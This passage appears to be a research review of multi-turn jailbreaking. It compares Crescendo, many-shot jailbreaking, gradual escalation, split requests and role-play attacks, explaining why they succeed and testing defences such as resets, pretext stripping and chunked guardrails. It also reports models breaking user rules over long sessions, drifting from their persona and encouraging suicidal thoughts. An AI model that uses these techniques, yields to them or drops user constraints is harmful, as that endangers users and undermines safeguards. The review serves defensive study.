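Many-shot jailbreaking, one of the attacks in the original Crescendo comparison, needed a long context window but wasn't gradual. It fills a single message with many examples of harmful compliance. With the recommended 128 examples, the input came to about 33,000 tokens, so Russinovich and colleagues had to use the larger version of GPT-4 and cut the number of examples to 100. Longer windows made this attack possible, but a reset doesn't stop it because it arrives in one message.

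## Does the accumulated history cause the success?

Suppose a model refuses a request at the start of a conversation and fulfils it eight turns later. The length of the history may have weakened the model's safeguards, whatever the history was about. The order of the turns may instead be responsible, if each step made the next look like a small and reasonable extension of what the model had already done. Or the longer conversation may just have given the manipulator more attempts, one of which happened to work.

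A reset helps only if the accumulated history makes the manipulation succeed, through its volume or its order. If success comes from the extra attempts instead, the manipulator could make them in separate conversations and succeed just as often.

Comparing the lengths of successful and failed attacks doesn't show whether the accumulated history causes the success. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes a set of Crescendo attacks in which the successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. All the failed ones ran to the limit of eight turns, because the attacking program stopped early only when it succeeded. This stopping rule can make long conversations look safer than short ones, regardless of how the model responds to history. To find the cause, researchers have to change the history and keep everything else the same.

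### The same last message with and without its history

The most direct test keeps the last message x fixed and compares p(y | x, c) with p(y | x, ∅). Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, did this with 1,500 scripted conversations of five user messages each. In one condition the model received all five messages in turn, and in the other it received only the last one, in an empty conversation. A second model judged the replies and agreed with human raters 98% of the time. These are the success rates:

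| Model | Illegal activities, with history | Illegal activities, without | Offensive content, with history | Offensive content, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | 80.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
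| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On GPT-4o mini, the history accounts for nearly all of the success with illegal activities. Extra attempts can't explain this, since the scripts were fixed in advance and included the final request only once in each condition. On GPT-5, the last message alone succeeded about two-thirds as often as the full conversation. The history made little difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused almost everything with or without it. The history mattered less for offensive content, and it lowered the success rate on GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini.

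The last message contained its own cover story, which may be why it often worked without the four earlier messages. The comparison therefore measures only what they added. It may also overstate their effect, because Kumarappan and Mujoo chose their scripts after testing which ones worked best.

They suggest a defence called pretext stripping, in which a safety check looks at the last message without its history. According to their figures, its effectiveness would depend heavily on the model and the subject. If the check judged each message as the model did in an empty conversation, it would stop nearly all of GPT-4o mini's failures on illegal activities but let through 88% of the requests for offensive content.

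This experiment shows that four earlier messages can cause a model to comply. It doesn't show whether those messages had to lead up to the request, or whether any four harmless messages would have had the same effect.

### Volume against order

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey in computer security), tried to separate the effect of volume from that of order. They put 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, to four models in three ways: making the request once, repeating it up to ten times in the same conversation with new wording after each refusal, or escalating gradually towards it within ten turns.

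| Model | Single request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request raised the success rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points, while escalating over a conversation of similar length raised it by 39 to 62 points. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of the steps contributes to success beyond the effect of conversation length.

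That is probably right, but the repeated request is a poor proxy for volume because it fills the history with refusals. In the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, every refusal counts as evidence for the well-behaved writer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found experimental support for this in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They inserted a refusal into the history of a role-play attack and left the final request unchanged, and compliance fell wherever they put the refusal. So in the repeated-request condition, up to nine refusals worked against any weakening caused by length alone.

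The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because it depends on the judge. The escalation came from the Foot-In-The-Door attack, whose success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues used a single judge for all three conditions and counted a reply as a success if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. A lenient judge would still favour escalation, because escalation often ends in a partial answer that such a judge will count as a success, whereas a single request usually ends in a plain refusal. The true gap on GPT-4o may be much smaller than 59 points.

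Their second experiment partly avoids the problem of repeated refusals. Before each of 50 harmful requests, they asked a series of related questions that another team had graded for maliciousness. The number of turns was the same in every condition, but the questions grew steadily more malicious in one, stayed mild in another, and covered the full range in shuffled order in a third.

| Model | Rising | Repeated mild | Shuffled |
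|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

On five of the seven models, mild questions did as well as escalating ones or came within 10 percentage points, which is five requests out of 50. The mild conversations contained no escalation before the final request, so the amount of preceding text could still explain the success. However, the kind of text may matter too. The mild questions were related to the subject and easy for the model to answer, and nobody tested the same amount of text on an unrelated subject.

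Llama 3 and Gemma 2 were harder to manipulate, and on these models the rising sequence succeeded more often than the mild one, by 36 and 24 points respectively. Even so, the mild questions had more than half as large an effect on Llama 3 as the rising sequence did. The paper reports that they raised the success rate by 46 points to a final rate of 46%, so the rate must have started at about zero.

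The shuffled sequences are harder to interpret. Shuffling made the attack fail on the two Vicuna models but hardly mattered on Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. One plausible reason is that shuffling puts some of the worst questions early, the model refuses them, and those refusals make it more cautious. Order would then matter mainly because a gradual approach avoids refusals. This explanation fits Mistral, which by the paper's figures complied with about 68% of requests at the start and so refused few, but not Qwen2, which started at about zero and still ended at 94%.

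Order clearly matters on some models. In another comparison, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues kept the number of steps and the final level of maliciousness the same, and changed only how they spread the increase over the steps. The success rate ranged from 20% to 96% on Llama 3, far more variation than chance would produce with 50 requests, but only from 86% to 100% on Vicuna 7B.

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and several were easy to jailbreak by any method. Escalation had its largest lead over mild questions on two of the more resistant models, so order might matter more on current models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

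### Evidence on length from other tasks

A study without any manipulation provides better evidence on length. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on ordinary tasks such as coding and mathematics. They took finished conversations in which the user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced each of the model's replies except the last with a neutral acknowledgement, and had the model write the last reply again. In a sample of 264 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the acknowledgement until it had as many words as the original replies, the gain was 0.068.

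The harm here therefore came from what the old replies contained, and the number of words made no difference. The harm also tended to come from particular replies. The team took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations, although most replacements changed nothing. Mishandling a programming task because of earlier mistakes is different from dropping safeguards, but both depend on how the model uses its own previous replies.

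*APort Vault* (2026), a test of whether attackers can get an AI agent to make payments it shouldn't, suggests that conversation length does not weaken safeguards in general. If it did, multi-turn attacks of every kind should have benefited, but only one category showed a large increase. Forbidden payments in that category rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn ones, and a single technique was responsible. They stayed very rare in the other categories. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations exposed more weaknesses than single messages with the same harmful aims, which could be an effect of length. However, a language model wrote new single messages for the comparison, so the wording changed along with the length.

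### Extra attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n.

On GPT-4o, a single request worked 12% of the time. Ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 72% chance of at least one success, and gradual escalation over ten turns succeeded 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 40% for Llama 3.3 70B, where escalation reached 44%, and 98% for Llama 3, where it reached 96%. So ten attempts could in principle account for nearly all of escalation's advantage over a single request on these three models.

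But the formula gives an upper limit unless rewording makes the later attempts better than the first. The 12% is an average over 100 different requests, and repeating a request that GPT-4o always refuses doesn't help. The repeated-request condition reached 18%, far below 72%. But those attempts were all in one conversation, where each refusal stayed in the context and may have made the next more likely. A better control would put each reworded request into a new conversation. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues didn't run this control, which is unfortunate because a manipulator would do the same with a model that resets after every message.

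Li, Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this. Their role-play attack, STAR, can take up to seven turns, and the complete version succeeded on 94% of JailbreakBench requests with Llama 3 8B. They then removed its parts one at a time. Removing the history, so that every message stood alone, lowered the success rate by 25.5 points, the largest drop from any single change. They conclude that such failures "cannot be attributed to isolated prompts". But the attack still succeeded about 68% of the time, nearly three-quarters of its original rate, with what amounts to a reset after every turn. Each message still contained the invented role and a softened version of the request, and the attacking program still had a record of what had failed before.

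Removing the attack's retries lowered the success rate by 19.7 points. Without retries, the attack had fewer attempts, and the model's refusals also stayed in the history. The drop therefore doesn't isolate the effect of extra attempts.

How much extra attempts help also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues cut the budget from 50 exchanges to ten, Crescendo's success rate on four models changed by −3.2 to +5.0 points, and the Foot-In-The-Door attack's fell by at most 7.5. The success rates of the three other attacks, which search more widely and drop approaches that aren't working, fell by 12 to 36 points. Similarly, *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compared automated searches for messages that draw out unwanted behaviour. Searching over several turns did better than searching for a single message on some tasks and models but not others.

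Manipulators succeed more often when they learn from earlier attempts. In another experiment, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues gave three versions of the X-Teaming attack the same seven turns and the same number of retries. One version followed a single fixed plan and succeeded on 54% of requests with GPT-4o. Another used a language model to read the whole conversation and choose among several plans, and it succeeded on 82%. On Gemini 3.1 Flash, the figures were 27% and 47%. Having more plans to choose from may explain some of the gain, but the number of turns can't. The history gave the attacker useful information, whatever its effect on the target, and the attacker keeps that information after a reset.

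### How much of the history an attack needs

Wei and colleagues asked how many of the user's messages a successful attack still needs once somebody has found them. They took a finished attack, removed messages from the beginning, and sent the remaining ones, word for word, in a new conversation. The model wrote new replies. They call the smallest number of messages that still works the effective horizon:

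H = min { k : v(k) ≥ v − ε }.

Here v is the score the judge gave the original attack, v(k) is the score when only the last k messages are sent, and ε is the largest drop in score that still counts as the same progress. In the paper's worked example, a five-turn attack scores 5 out of 5, its last two messages alone also score 5, and the last one alone scores 4, so H is 2 and the first three messages were unnecessary.

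Dividing H by the number of turns gives the share of its messages that an attack needed. For two-turn attacks, the average share was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail, an attack whose messages come from a specially trained model. A two-turn attack needs either one message or both, so these averages mean that 54% of the X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail attacks needed only their last message. For longer attacks, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6. In the largest sample, 111 successful five-turn attacks, it was 0.51, or about 2.6 messages out of five.

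Several things likely explain why half of the messages are enough. The later messages often contain much of the setting, and the model's new replies fill in some of what is missing. Some of the early messages were probably experiments that led nowhere. Influence may also fade from turn to turn, leaving the early messages with little effect by the end. The result is harder to explain if influence simply adds up. The attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, so they should have built up little more influence than they needed, and removing half of the messages should usually have made them fail.

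These attacks needed only a short preparation immediately before the request, which doesn't fit the picture of slowly built trust. Models with no record of the first half of the attack complied as fully as before. A romance-baiting victim, by contrast, hands over money because of months of earlier messages, and a stranger who received only the last few days of the correspondence would probably be baffled. A reset halfway through the attack would often have made no difference to the model's final reply. A reset just before the last message would have stopped many of the attacks, but only until the manipulator sent the previous one or two messages again.

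The removed messages may still have been necessary for finding the attack. X-Teaming writes each message after seeing the model's reply to the previous one, so it might never have found its last two messages without the first three. Wei and colleagues stress this point and have some evidence for it. When they trained attacking models and gave the early messages no credit for the final success, the attacks became less successful in four of nine tests, though they improved in the other five. Giving the early messages a little credit improved the results in all nine. A manipulator may therefore need a long conversation to discover a short attack, but only once, because they can then use the attack in another conversation.

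The measure probably makes attacks look somewhat shorter than they are. The model's replies vary between runs, and Wei and colleagues recorded the shortest sequence that worked in a replay, rather than the shortest that works reliably. Suppose the last message alone succeeds in 30% of replays and the full sequence in 90%. The history then makes a large difference, yet 30% of cases will have an effective horizon of 1. Wei and colleagues suggest repeated replays as an improvement. The result also depends on the judge, because a stricter one might give the same score only when more of the original conversation was replayed.

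A second experiment, which includes models from 2026, gives better evidence that old turns can fail to help an attack or even hinder it. In the ten-turn results given earlier, an attacker whose first five turns had failed continued the whole conversation. Wei and colleagues also let the attacker go back to its most successful turn, keeping either all the earlier messages or only those needed to reproduce that turn's score. With X-Teaming, the five extra turns raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 points when the attacker continued the whole conversation, 10.5 when it went back with all the earlier messages, and 17.4 when it kept only the necessary ones. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the final success rates were 22.0%, 25.1% and 33.9%, respectively.

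The longest history was the worst starting point for an attack, or tied for worst, on every model, which is the opposite of what would happen if volume wore down a model's safeguards. Extra attempts don't explain the X-Teaming result. Finding the shortened history took additional messages, but the attacks also finished sooner, and on GPT-5.6 Luna the total was slightly lower than for the full conversation. With the ActorBreaker attack, the shortened history again did best, but it took about 40% more messages in total, so some of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

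### Where the studies conflict

Li, Zhang and colleagues report experiments that seem to contradict the effective-horizon result. They edited the histories of their role-play attacks while keeping the final request the same. Compliance fell substantially when they shuffled the earlier scenes, and also when they cut each scene to 30% or 50% of its text. They infer that the model's compliance depends on the whole path of the conversation, which would mean that half of the path should not be enough for an attack to succeed.

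The results conflict partly because the two teams measured differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues averaged over all the conversations they edited, so their result falls if even some attacks depend on the missing text. Wei and colleagues looked for the shortest sequence that worked in each attack, as a share of its messages. An average share of 0.5 or 0.6 is compatible with many attacks needing every message, as long as others need only one or two. The teams also cut the text differently. Removing whole messages from the beginning leaves the later ones intact, while cutting every scene in half also removes text from the recent ones. Finally, the model could give new answers in the replays, whereas the edited histories were fixed.

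In the edited histories, keeping only the last scene produced more compliance than keeping the last two, so more history weakened the attack, as it did in Wei and colleagues' work. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the middle of the story becomes distracting once its beginning is gone.

They also measured internal activity in Llama 3 8B. Earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that is strong when a model is about to refuse, and had shown that suppressing it stops the model from refusing. In the model's final layer, activity in this direction measured 2.35 for the original harmful request. It was 0.13 after the first turn of the role-play attack, 0.08 after the second, and slightly below zero after the third. About 94% of the fall therefore came in the first turn, which had no earlier conversation to build on. The team describes a sudden crossing followed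 by small steps. On this measure, the invented role and softer wording accounted for most of the drop, and a manipulator can include both in the first message after a reset.

The success of the condensed jailbreaks in *M2S* supports the same conclusion. It shows that the model need not have agreed to anything beforehand, though the earlier content may still be necessary, because a condensed message can include all of it. The people in Freedman and Fraser's first experiment mostly had to do the small favour before it affected them, but for a model, a written account of the earlier requests can be enough.

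## Does a long context weaken safeguards without any manipulator?

In the experiments so far, someone was usually trying to make the model misbehave, so longer conversations also contained more hostile material. Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of hostile content by filling the context with harmless text, or by having an ordinary user work with the model for a long time. If length alone weakened safeguards, a manipulator would only need to fill the context window, not build trust, and a reset would help even when nobody was attacking. On most recent models, length alone makes little difference to whether they refuse a plainly harmful request. It has more effect on whether they still follow instructions that a user gave much earlier in the session.

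### Harmless padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) took tasks from AgentHarm, a public test of whether AI agents will use software tools for purposes such as fraud or disinformation. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to these tasks: random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. They used the easiest versions, which spell out each step, so that any failure would come from the padding rather than the task's difficulty.

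With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, while GPT-5's stayed very high. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of the harmful tasks without padding and fewer with it, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives two figures. The rate with 200,000 tokens is about 10% in the abstract, but in the results section it became "half as high", which would be about 40%.

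Neither change is strong evidence about the models' judgement, because the padding also made them less capable overall. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it could hardly have carried out the harmful tasks it no longer refused. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its new refusals. At 800,000 tokens the model refused less often than at 200,000, although its abilities had declined further.

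The padding in these tests came after the task, whereas in a conversation the history comes before the latest request. When Hadeliya and colleagues put the padding first, the two models they tested lost their abilities more slowly. The headline figures therefore probably overstate the effect of a long chat.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, ran a more informative test on 15 models. They placed each of 100 AdvBench requests inside a longer text and ended with a neutral question that asked the model to put the information together. The text contained the harmful request word for word in one condition and only pieces of it in the others, with none stating the whole aim. A reply counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the top score on a five-point scale. The table gives the percentage of safe replies for requests stated in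 full and for requests split into two pieces.

| Model | Stated in full, no added text | Stated in full, 64,000 tokens | Split, no added text | Split, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 92% | 40% | 32% |
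| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 33% | 2% |
| Average of all 15 | 100% | 95% | 60% | 45% |

The models nearly always handled the explicit request safely, even in a long text, with the serious exception of Gemini 3 Flash. Splitting the request lowered the average by 40 points with no added text, and adding text lowered it by another 15. Nearly all of that further drop had already happened at 16,000 tokens, where the average was 46%, so safeguards weakened little more as the text grew further.

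The models reconstructed harmless aims from similar pieces with high accuracy, so they probably understood the harmful aims too but failed to refuse them. More reasoning effort helped but didn't solve the problem. Gradual escalation may exploit the same weakness, because a user who escalates may never state the harmful aim either. But the weakness doesn't depend on a long history, and someone has to split the request on purpose.

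### Filters that read long conversations

Many products also use a guardrail, a separate classifier that reads messages or replies and flags harmful ones. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 13 guardrails, two of them at two levels of strictness. As the text grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the average share of harmful passages caught fell from 76% to 25%. The guardrails still recognised harmless texts about as well as before.

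Chen and colleagues then filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia text. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the original loss came from the harmful passage making up a smaller share of the classifier's input. In a test on six guardrails, shortening the input to just the harmful passage raised detection from 48% to 70%, while shortening it to the same amount of random surrounding text lowered detection to 24%.

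A company can therefore improve its classifier without interrupting the user, by having it read a long conversation in chunks. This in effect resets the classifier between chunks while the model keeps its history. Reading in chunks improved detection in the paper's tests, but it should work poorly against the split requests of Fu and colleagues, since a chunk may contain only one innocent-looking piece.

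### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that hundreds of examples of harmful compliance in one message could override a model's safety training. The examples are invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the real question comes last. According to Anthropic's summary of the research (*Many-shot jailbreaking*, 2024), a handful of examples usually still led to a refusal, but harmful replies became more likely beyond a certain number. The team tested up to 256 examples.

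The effect followed a power law. If P(n) is the probability of the harmful answer after n examples, the relationship has roughly the form

−log P(n) = C·n^(−α),

where C and α are positive numbers that depend on the model and the type of request. Every doubling of n shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. Take made-up values of 10 for C and 0.5 for α. The probability is then 0.005% after one example, 8% after 16, 29% after 64 and 54% after 256. A test with only a few examples would suggest that the model was safe.

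Models learn harmless tasks from examples along the same kind of curve, so the attack seems to exploit a useful ability. This may explain why it often worked better on larger models, which tend to learn better from examples. Anthropic also tried training a model to refuse such prompts, but that only increased the number of examples needed. In the formula, this would correspond to a larger C. If α is 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of examples the attacker needs, and a longer context window can easily hold them. Screening and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

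Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) later tested whether the examples had to be harmful. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, they filled up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, ordinary prose or meaningless filler. On several Llama models, the harmless exchanges and the filler worked at least as well as the harmful ones. They conclude that the length of the context matters more than its content.

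Kim and colleagues' main experiments also instructed the model to play a role that encouraged compliance, so they aren't strong evidence that length alone weakens safeguards. With a harmless instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the context approached its maximum length. Under the role instruction, attack success peaked at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit. The study mainly tested open models from 2024. GPT-5.2 and the Claude models remained stable at 64,000 tokens, which suggests that not all newer models share the problem.

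It may be possible to counter the examples without removing them. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) likens their effect to a small amount of further training, and proposes countering it by adding one fixed example of safe behaviour to the context. Unlike a reset, this would leave the user's history intact.

### Rules from early in a session

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy their inbox but to delete nothing without approval. After a hundred turns on other topics, the user asks the agent to carry on with the inbox, and it starts deleting emails without asking. Nobody has manipulated it, and the rule is still in its context.

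*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 103 scenarios of this kind, each in four versions. The versions varied in whether the history between the rule and the resumed task was short or long, and in whether the user repeated the rule when resuming the task. The table shows how often each model completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
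|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5's failure rate rose twelvefold when the conversation was long and the user had not repeated the rule, but neither condition raised it alone. Only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that failed most of the tasks anyway, often broke the rule in a long conversation even when the user had just repeated it.

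The long histories had 56 to 160 turns but only about 6,000 tokens, or 0.6% of a million-token window. A model can therefore overlook a rule long before its context window fills up. Shen and colleagues also tested a program that finds the relevant earlier rules, restates them and checks each action before the agent carries it out. With this program, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions. A reset alone would make matters worse here, because it would remove the rule along with the chatter that followed, and the user would have to restate the rule.

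The type of rule may also matter. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a routine debugging job and a list of formatting rules that included both requirements and prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16, while it included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed data broke prohibitions significantly more often than requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules throughout.

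A ban on bullet points is a mild stand-in for a ban on revealing passwords, and nobody has trained these models to avoid bullet points. The rules are described as standing instructions in the paper's abstract, but the models read them in a file during the second turn, which may have given the rules less authority. Failures increased with the number of tokens in the context but not with the number of turns. However, in the two models also tested with neutral padding of similar length, 62 to 100% of the effect of added text came from its content.

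OpenAI has seen the same weakness in its own models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that they were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. OpenAI trained a new internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, to remember its instructions. This kept the model aligned for longer, though OpenAI gives no figures.

Long runs also give a model more opportunities to break a rule. If the chance of a violation is 1% at each opportunity, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 63% chance of at least one violation in a hundred opportunities, even if the model never becomes less careful. Shen and colleagues prove that the chance is at least this high even when the opportunities aren't independent, as long as the risk at each one never falls below 1%. Dividing the work into many short sessions wouldn't change this figure unless it also made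 the model more careful at each opportunity.

### Persona drift

A model can also drift gradually from the assistant character its developer trained, which researchers call persona drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's average activity when it answered as itself and when it played characters from a list of 275, such as a bard or a ghost. The difference between the two averages is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it shows how assistant-like the model is in that reply.

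Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, and the subject of a conversation mattered more than its length. The three models stayed within their normal range during coding and writing help. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although no user was attempting a jailbreak.

Lu and colleagues next tried to predict a model's position from the meaning of the user's latest message. The message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

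This bears on whether influence adds up. If z is the model's position after turn t and u is the push from the latest message, accumulating influence would mean

z(t) = z(t − 1) + u(t),

apart from random variation. The latest message would then determine the change in position, so the change should be the easier of the two to predict. Lu and colleagues found the opposite, which fits a model that mostly reacts to the latest message, wherever it was before. A reset would then do little if the user's next message was of the same kind.

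However, the figures don't rule out slow accumulation. Suppose each distressed message moves the model very slightly, and its position also varies a lot at random between replies. The change on any one turn would be almost unpredictable, but the small shifts would add up over a dozen turns, and the subject of the latest message would then roughly predict the model's position. The latest message also depends on the history, since the user wrote it in response to everything before it. Sending the late messages in an empty conversation would show how much the history contributes.

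One of the paper's case studies suggests that the influence can fade while the history is still there. A jailbreak cast Qwen 3 32B as a seller of inside information, and the model answered several unethical questions. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs but complied in the other half. In the paper's broader tests without a jailbreak, the three models gave harmful answers to only 0.5 to 4.5% of harmful questions, so a fresh conversation would probably have been safer than a change of subject.

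To test whether drift is linked to harmful answers, Lu and colleagues assigned a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. Harmful answers were more common when the first reply was further from the assistant end, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Drift is not harmful in itself, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. When the researchers kept internal activity within its usual range, harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on the researchers' tests. This method limits drift without removing any history, but it requires access to the model's internals. None of the three models tested was a frontier model, and real users may behave differently from the simulated ones.

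Models drift even when no person takes part. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model discuss controversial topics for up to 20 turns. Each model's replies gradually settled into a characteristic range of style and content, even when neither copy had a side to defend. This supports the view that drift levels off, as it did in Dongre and colleagues' rewriting experiment. However, Ko and Geiping measured the replies' style and content rather than their safety, and replies that have stabilised could still be unsafe.

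### Conversations with people in distress

Lu and colleagues' most worrying examples involved simulated users in emotional distress. In one, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Developers have also reported failures with real users. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI published no failure rate, but its admission deserves weight because the company can observe far more long conversations than outside researchers can.

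Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations selected because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published in May 2026, reports further gains in long conversations, with safe responses improving by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates or explain whether these are percentage points, so the remaining risk is unclear. Part of the improvement came from training the model to notice when something the user said earlier changes the meaning of a later request, which it can't do if a reset has removed the earlier messages.

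### What a manipulator adds to length

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for agents that use tools, lets readers compare the effect of extra turns with that of a user who adapts to the replies. GPT-4o behaved unsafely in 5% of cases when a hostile user had one turn. With the full number of turns, the rate was 11% if the user couldn't see the model's replies and 22% if the user could. Seeing the replies also raised the rate from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3% to 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Extra turns therefore helped a hostile user somewhat even without adaptation, perhaps by allowing more attempts, but most of GPT-4o's increase came from the user adapting to its replies.

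Hostile content may keep affecting a model's replies after the user becomes milder. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes conversations, some of them 101 steps long, in which a simulated user kept pressing for harmful help. After 30 to 40 steps, the user's messages were mostly becoming safer, but the model's replies continued to get worse. If the latest message alone determined safety, the replies should have improved. The earlier requests and the model's own unsafe answers were still in the context and may have encouraged more unsafe answers, although the paper cautions that this may not be the only cause. A reset would remove that material, but we still lack a comparison of replies to the same late message with and without the hostile history.

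## Can sustained persuasion change a model's views and actions?

A con artist does not have to ask for anything forbidden. Victims of romance-baiting break no rule when they put money into a trading platform, and neither does a model when it gives a discount or changes its mind about a moral question. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore offers little protection against this kind of manipulation. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how employees goaded a modified version of Claude, which was running a small office shop, into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

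Experiments show that persuasion can change a model's stated views and its actions within one conversation. It is harder to tell how much of this change is due to manipulation, since a good argument should change a model's views.

### Views and actions before and after a debate

Geng and colleagues compared models' answers before and after conversations with another model. One of their comparisons used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questionable requests that some models accept and others refuse. Either the two models debated a question from opposite sides, or one spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other with an assigned technique, such as presenting facts or citing the support of high-status people.

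The team also measured behaviour by asking the model which action it would take, or by having it choose between software tools where each choice implied a position. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs and actions that changed. Its persuasion figures are for attempts that presented facts.

| Model | Stated belief, debate | Stated belief, persuasion | Behaviour, debate | Behaviour, persuasion |
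|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |

These percentages include any changes that would have happened by chance if the researchers had asked the same question twice. But on a scale from 0 to 100, debates moved GPT-5's agreement an average of 29 points from its first position and Claude Sonnet 4's an average of 19 points, so the models weren't only switching sides on borderline questions.

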